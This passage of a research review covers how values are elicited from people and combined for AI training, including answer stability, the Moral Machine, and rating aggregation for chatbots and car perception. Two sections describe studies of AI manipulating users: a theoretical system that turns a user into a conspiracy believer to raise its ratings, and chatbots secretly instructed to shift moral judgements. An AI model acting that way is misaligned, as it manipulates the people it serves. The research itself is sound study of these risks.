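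The paper reports no results from a model trained on the graph. As an illustration, it includes a conversation between one author and a version of GPT-4 prompted to look up suitable cards before each reply. The replies follow the cards closely, but one conversation can't show whether the method produces better behaviour in general. Klingefjord and colleagues said they were training a model on a new, larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer that model.

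### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that helps an individual user work out what a word such as "respectful" means to her. The system then builds a *reward model*, software that can score another program's behaviour in the user's place while that program trains.

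Their first study used a simple game in which four characters gather apples and rubbish on a six-by-six grid. Each character owns a quarter of the grid as its orchard, and the user judges whether one of them behaves respectfully. The dialogue has four steps.

1. The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of play into groups of similar ones and shows the user a typical recording from each group. She says in one to three sentences whether the character was respectful, and why.
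2. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, guesses what she is basing her answers on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things that she might consider, such as whether it steals apples. She corrects the guess, adopts or rejects the suggestions, and can explain the recordings again.
3. The system looks for a recording that it can't classify confidently and asks her about that one. It measures confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful", so 0.52 against 0.48 would prompt a question and 0.99 against 0.01 would not.
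4. A language model receives everything she has said and labels new recordings 1 if they fit her definition and 0 if they don't.

Twenty-one people used the system for this game. Another nine used it for scenarios from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 more cases. The researchers set 20 of these aside for testing and used the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks, which learned from the labels alone. They also tested a shorter version of their system that used only the explanations from step 1.

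| Method | Respect in the game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

For the game, the scores average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would give 50%. The networks in the car column received each scenario as a list of features. When they received pictures instead, accuracy was 67% for individual networks and 77% for the shared one.

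In both studies, the full dialogue predicted people's labels better than their first explanations did. In the game, it also predicted them better than the networks did. Participants mentioned 12 different signs of respect, and only two of them used the same set. A network trained on the pooled labels of people who meant different things by "respectful" did no better than guessing, even with 630 labels.

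The car results support learning from choices. Thirty labels from one person gave 79% accuracy, well above the 65% from the dialogue. People agreed more about these scenarios, and the list of features already contained most of what they cared about, so the networks had less to learn.

Blair and colleagues emphasise that the dialogue needs only a handful of examples per person, but it doesn't save people time. The dialogue about the car took 18.5 minutes on average, while labelling 50 scenarios took just under 12, or about 7 minutes for 30. For the game, the dialogue took 16 minutes, while 30 labels would have taken about 8. People may have labelled faster because they had already thought the subject through in the dialogue, but labelling was clearly the better use of time for the car. That study had only nine people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

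Blair and colleagues didn't train any game character or car with their reward models. They cite an earlier study in which trained agents were about as accurate as the reward models used to train them. Even if that holds here, a character trained on the 68% model would often get rewards that its user disagrees with.

### Training vision models on similarity judgements

Both of these methods rely on people putting their reasons into words. Vision researchers have instead tried to teach networks how people think by asking people which pictures look alike. A network represents each picture as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and treats two pictures as similar if their lists are similar. Researchers can ask people which of three pictures is the odd one out, then adjust the network until its embeddings lead to the same answers.

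Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in 2025 with several large, general-purpose vision models. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the earlier study, compared the adjusted models with the originals. One model's agreement with people about the odd one out rose from 38.6% to 57.9%, compared with 33% for guessing.

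A model adjusted in this way still gives each picture one fixed embedding, whereas people judge similarity differently depending on what else they see. For example, a picture of a horse pulling a cart resembles a picture of a dog because both contain an animal, and a picture of a canoe because both contain a vehicle. When a picture of a deer is shown beside these three, people pick the canoe as the odd one out.

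Born and colleagues added a component that uses the context picture to change how much each part of the embedding counts. In a much simplified version, each picture has two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1), and the similarity of two pictures is

a × (product of their animal numbers) + v × (product of their vehicle numbers)

With a = v = 1, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe. If the deer raises a to 2 and lowers v to 0.5, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and its similarity to the canoe becomes 0.5, so the canoe is the odd one out. The real embeddings have 768 numbers, and the network learns from people's answers how each context should change the importance of those numbers.

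For the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already adjusted, taking account of context raised accuracy from about 59% to between 67% and 69%. The test used more than 125,000 cases, so the gain is statistically solid, but the way Born and colleagues built those cases may exaggerate it. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They never picked an odd one out. The researchers made sets of three by adding one of the unchosen pictures to the two chosen ones, and they counted the unchosen picture as the odd one out and the central picture as the context. A model could therefore do well by finding the picture least like the context, without learning much about how context changes the similarity of the other two. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have introduced regularities of this kind.

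### Marking the part of the picture that matters

People can also correct a network by marking the region of a picture that it should rely on. Suppose most pedestrians in the training photographs are on zebra crossings. A network may learn to use the stripes as a sign that a person is present, and then miss someone on an unmarked road. The label "person" can't correct this, because it is right in every photograph. If people mark the pedestrian's body, engineers can add a second term to the training objective:

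total loss = usual loss + λ × influence of pixels outside the marked region

A pixel's influence is how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, and λ sets how heavily training penalises relying on the wrong pixels. Relying on the stripes now increases the loss, so training pushes the network towards using the body.

In 2022, Fel and colleagues used a related method with maps of the image regions that people rely on to recognise objects. They found that, across 84 networks, the more accurate ones tended to rely on regions that matched the human maps less closely. Training networks on the human maps improved both the match and their accuracy.

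To correct a network this way, people have to notice what it relies on, and they can be confident about that but wrong. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people pictures that strongly activated one feature inside a vision model. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture, and others described it in words. The study analysed answers from 377 participants about six models. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features but scored lowest on locating them. Features were easier to understand in models whose broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, matched people's, but a closer match on fine details of similarity was not linked to easier understanding. These are correlations across only six models, so they don't show that training on similarity judgements would make a model easier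 to correct.

Learning to see exactly as people do wouldn't give a network their values. Two passengers can agree that a dark shape looks more like a person than a shadow, and still disagree about whether the car should brake at a 5% chance that it's a person or only at a 50% chance. Marking a pedestrian shows the network where to look, but not how bad it would be to miss her. A network could match every human similarity judgement and still use the equal-cost rule. Imitating human vision can also be the wrong goal. People see poorly at dusk, so a car that copied their vision would be more likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothes than one that saw better.

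### Rationalisations and leading questions

People may make a judgement by feel and find a reason for it afterwards. A parent deciding which of two patients should get a kidney might choose the one with a child out of sympathy, then say that the patient had waited longer. Software that learned "longest wait first" from her explanation would go against her preference whenever a childless patient had waited longer. In Blair and colleagues' study of the self-driving car, one participant admitted to deciding three or four of the hardest cases on first instinct, or "vibes", and others may have done the same without noticing.

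Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a reason can justify a choice even if it didn't cause it. If developers want software to act on grounds that people would defend, a reason that someone thinks of after choosing may still be worth learning. This argument is persuasive for a hospital, which has to justify its rules in public and can't cite a committee member's sympathies. It is less persuasive if the person would reject what her stated reason implies. Developers can check this by turning her stated reason into a rule, applying it to new cases, and showing her where the results differ from her own choices. She can then change the rule or decide that her choice was wrong.

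Influence from the interviewer is harder to detect. Several participants in the apple game said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the labels reflected their new definitions. The shorter version of the system had only their earlier explanations. Part of the full dialogue's advantage may come from predicting views that it had helped to form. That needn't be bad, since someone who had never thought about stolen apples may be glad that the system mentioned them. But the suggestions all came from the same language model, which could make people's definitions more alike than they would otherwise be.

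The risk is greater in Moral Graph Elicitation, where GPT-4 conducts the interview, drafts the card and writes the stories. The researchers instructed it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using real accounts from users' conversations instead. High satisfaction doesn't rule out this influence, because people may readily recognise themselves in a well-written card. Researchers could test for it directly by giving half of the participants an equally convincing story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also said the person had become wiser, the arrows in the graph would mainly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

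## Checking whether people's answers are stable

Surveys that collect moral judgements for AI nearly always ask each question only once, so developers can't tell whether a respondent would have answered differently two days later, and the system learns whichever answer she happened to give. Survey researchers have worried about unstable answers for decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1964 study by Converse in which people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave at another time. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion and answered anyway.

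### The same kidney case, up to ten times

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, the team behind the kidney interviews, invited members of the public to five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should have priority for a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including their number of dependants, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished all five sessions judged each of these pairs ten times. To stop people recognising the repeated pairs, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions on the screen.

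The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In one of the easier ones, patient A would gain five more years of life, but patient B did better on the other seven facts. In one of the hardest, each patient did better on four facts. For example, patient A had waited longer and had no criminal record, while patient B had more dependants and would gain more years of life.

For each person and each repeated pair, the researchers computed

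response stability = times the person chose their dominant answer / times they saw the pair

Response stability is the share of a person's answers that match their dominant answer, the one they chose at least half the time, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. The paper's prose describes it as the share of answers that deviate from the dominant one, but that contradicts both its formula and this range. Response instability is 1 minus stability. A participant who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8. Software that always makes the same prediction from the same facts can match at most eight of those ten answers, however much data it learns from.

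Participants departed from their dominant answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. A rate of 20% is worse than it sounds, because even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their dominant answer only about 34% of the time over six showings, or 38% over ten. These figures are below 50% because whichever answer comes up more often counts as dominant. Also, if a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

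*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) happened to find the same level of agreement in a quite different task. Ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study from the same group, also fits the kidney result. It analysed answers from 52 people who had attended up to ten sessions. In easy cases they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time, and in disputed cases between 86% and 88%. Only five people were consistent throughout. Misclicks are unlikely to explain the changes, because the survey asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People don't seem to have been rushing either. In one disputed case, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers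 that differed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the others.

The published rates describe only the 404 of the larger study's 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The others may well have been less consistent. All the participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, so doctors who allocate real kidneys might be steadier, or might waver for other reasons. Even the people who finished all five sessions did so in about eight days, which leaves little time for the experiences that change people's moral views.

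### Models fitted to each session

A person can waver over a few hard cases without changing how she decides in general. To look for wider changes, Keswani and colleagues took each person's 60 answers from each session and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts into a probability of choosing patient A. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs, and computed

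model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Low values mean the model is unstable. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

Two models of the same person can also disagree because 60 answers are too few to estimate the person's weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated participants who always applied the same rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longest and using other facts only to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88% of pairs. For real people the figure was about 80%, so more than half of the apparent change could come from fitting error. The formula in the later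 study corrects for chance agreement but not for fitting error. That error shouldn't grow with the number of days between sessions, however, so the weak decline in agreement over time is probably better evidence that people changed than the overall level of disagreement is.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
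|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, but started with more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, and changed their weights considerably |

The researchers propose a different explanation for each pattern. People who simplified may have worked out what mattered most to them. Those who kept weighing many facts in the same way may have wavered because weighing many facts leads to close calls. The last group may have treated each case separately, or answered partly at random. They decided faster than the third group, which fits the idea that they answered partly at random.

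These groups are rougher than they look in the table. A median split always labels about half the people unstable, however consistent they all are. In addition, the measure of model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, and most of the 404 people didn't complete all five sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, someone who attended three sessions would score lower than an equally consistent person who attended five.

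### The effect on prediction

To find out how much this matters for AI, the researchers trained several kinds of model to predict people's choices. One was a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a participant chooses one patient over the other. They trained a separate model for each participant, using a small neural network to produce the scores. On average, these models made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

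They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on answers pooled from all participants. The pooled model made more errors than the individual models in every group. The gap narrowed to 0.05, largely because errors increased more for stable participants than for unstable ones.

Some of the extra error was unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. People in the least stable group also used more facts, and a model needs more answers to learn a weight for each additional fact. But the models' errors for this group also tended to increase over time. Models trained on the first, third or fourth session became significantly less accurate on later questions, and the result for the second session fell just short of significance. Random inconsistency would keep the error rate high but wouldn't make it rise, so at least some of these people were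 probably changing how they answered over time.

### Revision, fatigue or chance

Suppose two participants, Dana and Eli, see the same pair of patients twice in each of three sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A, A | A, A | B, B |
| Eli | A, B | A, A | B, A |

Dana and Eli both chose A four times out of six, so each has a response stability of 0.67. Dana seems to have changed her mind, while Eli seems unable to decide. But two Bs can fall among six answers in 15 ways, so about one in 15 people who scatter two Bs at random will produce Dana's pattern. If Dana's change was real, she may have thought the case over between sessions and concluded that dependants matter more than she had assumed, or she may have been tired of the survey by the third session and looked at only one fact. Developers would want to learn from the first kind of change and ignore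 the second, but her choices are the same in both cases.

Keswani and colleagues say that their data can't settle this for individuals, because they don't know why anyone's answers changed. Both fatigue and a maturing view would produce the simplification seen among the steadier participants. The researchers argue that instability isn't just random noise, since it was higher for people who found a case difficult, used many facts or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this. In a Bradley-Terry model, a person whose values never change will still give mixed answers whenever two patients have similar scores, so chance alone would produce more switching in hard cases.

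Boerstler and colleagues add that some people may be indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick A on Monday and B on Wednesday without being inconsistent. But the outcome matters to the patients, so a hospital would still want to know that the software is reproducing an arbitrary choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort changed answers by cause. They searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 44. They classed 57% as answers with no real opinion behind them. For example, one person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 32% as opinions formed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role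 model. These percentages apply only to answers that changed a lot. The researchers chose between the two classes mainly by the topic of the exchange. That is sensible for a greeting, but the topic doesn't reveal what the person was thinking, and someone may have rated the reply about Kanye West carelessly too.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is to repeat each question and keep the most common answer. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, independently each time, a single question will record it 80% of the time, the majority of three answers 90%, and the majority of five 94%. This assumes that she has one lasting view and departs from it by chance. Dana's majority answer would be A even if she had changed her mind for good. Three more sessions in which she answered B would have made the majority B.

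Repeating cases is still useful when developers don't trust the majority. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that repeats can separate a person's own inconsistency from lasting differences between people. For example, if two different people disagree on a case 40% of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with herself 30% of the time, the remaining 10 points come from lasting differences. The calculation works only if people answer afresh each time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, they will look more settled than they are. The time between repeats also matters, because a person who switches within 20 minutes is less likely to have revised her values than one who switches after a week. Keswani and colleagues collected repeats after both short and long gaps, but their stability score pools them.

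Developers could instead give recent answers more weight, which would move the software towards B for Dana. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Son and others that does this for models that learn from comparisons. This approach assumes that later answers are better, and there is some evidence for that. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological evidence that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations as they make choices, so their first few answers may not reflect their eventual view. A few practice questions would deal with this problem. But by the end of a long survey, recent answers may be less reliable because people are tired.

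Noise-robust training, which Keswani and colleagues recommend for people who answer erratically, keeps all the answers but limits how much any one of them can influence the model. For both Dana and Eli, it would tend to treat the two Bs as errors. Its simpler forms assume that errors are equally likely in either direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues have evidence that they aren't. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. When the researchers left out the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

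That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the inconsistent people were wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Excluding inconsistent people could then exclude lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such exclusions lead to a better model. Consistency also doesn't prove that someone understood the question, since a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every repeat test.

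After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons where people had called one reply "much better", because "slightly better" answers were too inconsistent. This made the test less noisy but also easier. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases contain the most information about where a person draws the line, so a model that never learns from them may do worst where people most need help.

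Asking for reasons is the only one of these remedies that could show why Dana switched, and Keswani and colleagues recommend it. But it works only if people know how they decide. In their study, participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced them. The scores matched choices least well for the people with the most stable answers, who said they used more facts than their choices reflected. The differences between groups were only just significant, and disappeared when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them. Asking can also change the answer. It led two people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews to revise their view of whether dependants matter.

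For a hard case that matters, developers could combine these methods by repeating the question after a few days and, if someone's answer has changed, showing her both answers and asking which one she stands by. This lets her decide whether the change counts as a revision, though she might defend the newer answer merely because it is newer.

### Judgements about camera errors

None of these studies asked how serious a car's perception errors are, so we don't know whether their rates apply to that question. Boerstler and colleagues warn that choices about self-driving cars might give very different results. Answers about perception errors may be more stable, because almost everyone thinks missing a child is worse than braking for a shadow. But they may also be less stable, because the survey by Chan and colleagues used an unfamiliar scale that many respondents found hard.

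Small changes on that scale would matter. Suppose a respondent rates a missed person at 100,000 and a false alarm at 10,000. The ratio is 10, so the software should report a person when the probability that someone is there is above about 9%. If she sets the first slider one position lower the next day, the ratio is 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. Averaging over hundreds of people would cancel out much of this variation if it were random, but not if tired respondents tended towards the middle of the scale. Researchers could check by showing each respondent two or three of the pictures again, which would add only a few minutes to the survey.

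### Systems that change the answers

Like time and fatigue, the system that learns from people's answers can change those answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this with small mathematical examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first hates them and rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each one at +100. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that learns to maximise Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him, even though he didn't want that at the start.

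Judging everything by Bob's original views protects him here, but if he was already a believer when the developers asked, then under that standard the system should keep him one and win him back if he begins to doubt. Judging by his final views is worse, because any manipulation counts as a success if he approves of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this, since people rate a reply after reading it, when flattery may already have worked on them.

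They compare eight such standards and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of Bob, before and after, would be at least as well off as with no system. Under that standard, the system can do nothing in this example. The examples are invented and contain no human data, so they show that these failures are possible but not how often they occur.

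A cost matrix from a single survey is fairly safe in this respect, because nothing in the camera software's training rewards it for changing what respondents think. But the car would keep acting on the views people had on the day of the survey. A company could keep up with changing views by updating the matrix from passengers' ratings, but passengers who got used to late braking might stop objecting to it, and the company would take their silence as approval.

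Experiments with chatbots suggest that people's moral judgements shift in conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 when 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

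Unstable answers could explain part of this result. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings that are extreme partly by chance tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate again. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so its average would stay level even if both were moving towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant.

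In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), by contrast, people's priorities shifted towards personal concerns after they used a language model, but the shift had faded by the next task. A short-lived effect still matters if a chatbot conducts the survey, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, because people answer while the effect is strongest. Asking again a few weeks later would detect a shift that fades, but not one like the shift Teng and colleagues reported, because the new ratings would look stable. Developers who use a chatbot to ask about values therefore also need to record people's answers before the conversation starts.

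## Deciding whose answers count and how to combine them

Suppose we ask three people how much worse it is for a car's software to miss a pedestrian than to raise a false alarm. They answer 2, 10 and 100 times worse. All three understood the question, and each would give the same answer again next week. The software still needs a single ratio, r, because it reports a pedestrian whenever the probability that one is present exceeds 1/(1 + r).

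| Way of combining the answers | Ratio | Report a person above |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (2 + 10 + 100) / 3 | 37.3 | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean: cube root of 2 × 10 × 100 | 12.6 | 7.4% |
| Median | 10 | 9.1% |
| Mean of the three thresholds (33.3%, 9.1%, 1.0%) | 5.9 | 14.5% |
| Mean of the inverse ratios: (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3 | 4.9 | 16.9% |

If a patch of the image has a 10% chance of being a person, the software reports a person when developers use the median or either mean of the ratios, and road when they average the thresholds or the inverse ratios.

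The inverse ratios restate the same three answers, so that a false alarm is a half, a tenth or a hundredth as bad as a miss. Averaging the original ratios treats a false alarm as equally bad for everyone, and the person who said 100 then contributes 100 of the total of 112. Averaging the inverses treats a miss as equally bad for everyone, and the person who said 2 then contributes 0.5 of the total of 0.61. Developers therefore give most of the influence to either the most cautious or the least cautious person when they choose which mistake to use as the unit.

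The median and the geometric mean give the same threshold whichever unit developers use, which is a good reason to prefer them. They differ in how they treat extreme answers. If the person who said 100 changes it to 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.0003% with the arithmetic mean and to 0.37% with the geometric mean, but stays at 9.1% with the median. Chan and colleagues warned that an organised group might answer their survey in bad faith, and the median protects well against that. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so the cautious person could have said 11 instead of 100 without changing the result.

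There is also a case for the arithmetic mean, which would minimise total harm if the ratios measured harm and a false alarm did the same harm to everyone. But nobody can check those assumptions. The person who answered 2 may care just as much about pedestrians and find sudden braking terrifying. Chan and colleagues averaged the number of zeros in each answer, which amounts to a geometric mean and makes a step from 10 to 100 count as much as one from 100 to 1,000. That is defensible, but it reflects a view about how much weight strong opinions deserve, and the respondents had no say in it.

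### How much people disagree

The choice of average would hardly matter if people gave similar answers. The largest collection of opinions about self-driving cars comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a car that was about to crash and could only stay on course or swerve. Each option killed one group of up to five characters and spared another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all drawn from about 26 million combinations of nine factors, such as the characters' ages, their number, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

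For each factor, they calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than its opposite. The gap between young and old was 49 percentage points, equivalent to sparing the young about three times in four. People also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Almost 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed a preference.

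Awad and colleagues then described each of 130 countries by the strength of its nine preferences, and used a standard procedure to group similar countries. They found three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and many European countries
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

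The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

These clusters are easy to overinterpret. A grouping procedure will produce groups from almost any data, and the researchers first put all nine preferences on a common scale, so differences in a weak preference counted as much as differences in a strong one. The clusters differ mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. They also rest on national averages, which hide the minority of decisions that went the other way. Visitors to the site chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues caution that the samples may not represent their countries. Still, the more a country differed from the United States on the World Values Survey, an established international survey, the more its Moral Machine answers differed too (a correlation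 of 0.49), so the differences are probably not just due to who visited the site.

The Moral Machine can't supply confusion costs, however, because its scenarios left no doubt about who was on the road or who would die.

Disagreement is easier to see in ratings of chatbot replies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts related to gender. The researchers used a language model without safety filtering so that some replies would be objectionable. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Raters gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases, but this figure overstates the conflict because a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale count as different.

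Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Given the statistical model used, these percentages probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the rating scale, so the groups' typical ratings may have been closer than the percentages suggest.

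People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in all six groups. Developers who know that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore still know fairly little about how that person will rate a particular reply.

People may also use the same word and want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by 1,500 people for PRISM, a public collection of chatbot ratings. Of these people, 49% asked for truthfulness and 23% asked for friendly helpfulness, the next most common request.

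These figures count unprompted mentions. Someone who didn't mention politeness may take it for granted, so the figures don't show that most people are indifferent to it. PRISM also asked participants to rate the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes. Direct ratings like these are a better guide to how widely people share a value.

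People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, others wanted every side of a question, and others wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. If developers averaged how much these people value "truth", they would be combining answers about different things.

People disagreed about some traits. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49), so the exact shares are uncertain, but the quotations clearly show opposing views.

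### Who loses under each method

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 say that missing a pedestrian is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so they want the car to report a person when the probability that one is there is above 20%. The other 40 say it is 99 times as bad, which lowers their threshold to 1%.

| Method | What happens | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| One average | Every car gets a setting between the two | Both camps, to some extent |
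| Majority | Every car gets the larger camp's setting | The smaller camp |
| Separate models for known groups | Each group gets its own setting | Dissenters within a group, and outsiders whom its model affects |
| Learned clusters | Software finds groups from people's answers | People who fit none of the clusters |
| Deliberation, then a vote | People discuss the question first | People who can't take part, and those who lose the vote |

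The geometric mean of the hundred answers is 14.4, which sets the threshold at 6.5%. Nobody asked for that threshold, but both groups might accept it as a compromise. The arithmetic mean is 42, which sets the threshold at 2.3%, close to what the forty wanted but not to what the sixty wanted.

When there are only two possible reports, a majority vote on every patch gives the same result as the median, which here is a ratio of 4. The car would then drive on when there was a 19% chance of a person ahead, nineteen times the chance at which forty people wanted it to react. With three possible reports, majority preferences can form a cycle. Most people might prefer "person" to "vehicle", most might prefer "vehicle" to "road", and most might prefer "road" to "person". The report would then depend on which rule developers used to break the cycle.

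Ali and colleagues tested how combining ratings affects a trained model. They built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings, which came from about three raters per reply.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

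They conclude that disagreement is information that training should preserve, and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Part of the result may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement discards most of the replies. But the amount of data can't explain all of it, because averaging worked much better than using one rater, and both leave one number per reply. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, so most of the benefit seems to come from counting everyone's rating, whether or not the training data preserves the disagreement.

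#### Separate models for groups

Developers could instead train one model for each group. Ali and colleagues did this with seven language models, using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better-rated of two replies. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by a similar amount. In each pair, the group that had judged the original replies more leniently got the worse-scoring model, presumably because its ratings did less to train the model away from similar replies.

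Any claim that some groups produced better models depends on the judgment of GPT-4o-mini, the language model that scored the results. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A man who found the original replies harmless might disagree with both the scorer and the experts about what counts as toxic. For toxicity, the way of combining ratings also mattered more than the raters' gender. The gap between averaging and majority voting was about 7 points, twice the gap between the women's and men's models.

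Separate models suit chatbots fairly well, because one person's conversation mostly affects that person. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies consider adapting models to different sets of values, and 12% of the PRISM participants asked for some kind of customisation. But group models can fit individuals badly. A Black conservative woman belongs to three of the groups in the rating study, and a developer can't tell from her memberships which of the three models she should get. Separate models for cars raise a further difficulty, because cars share the road and a pedestrian from the cautious camp can't choose to encounter only cautious ones.

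#### Clusters learned from answers

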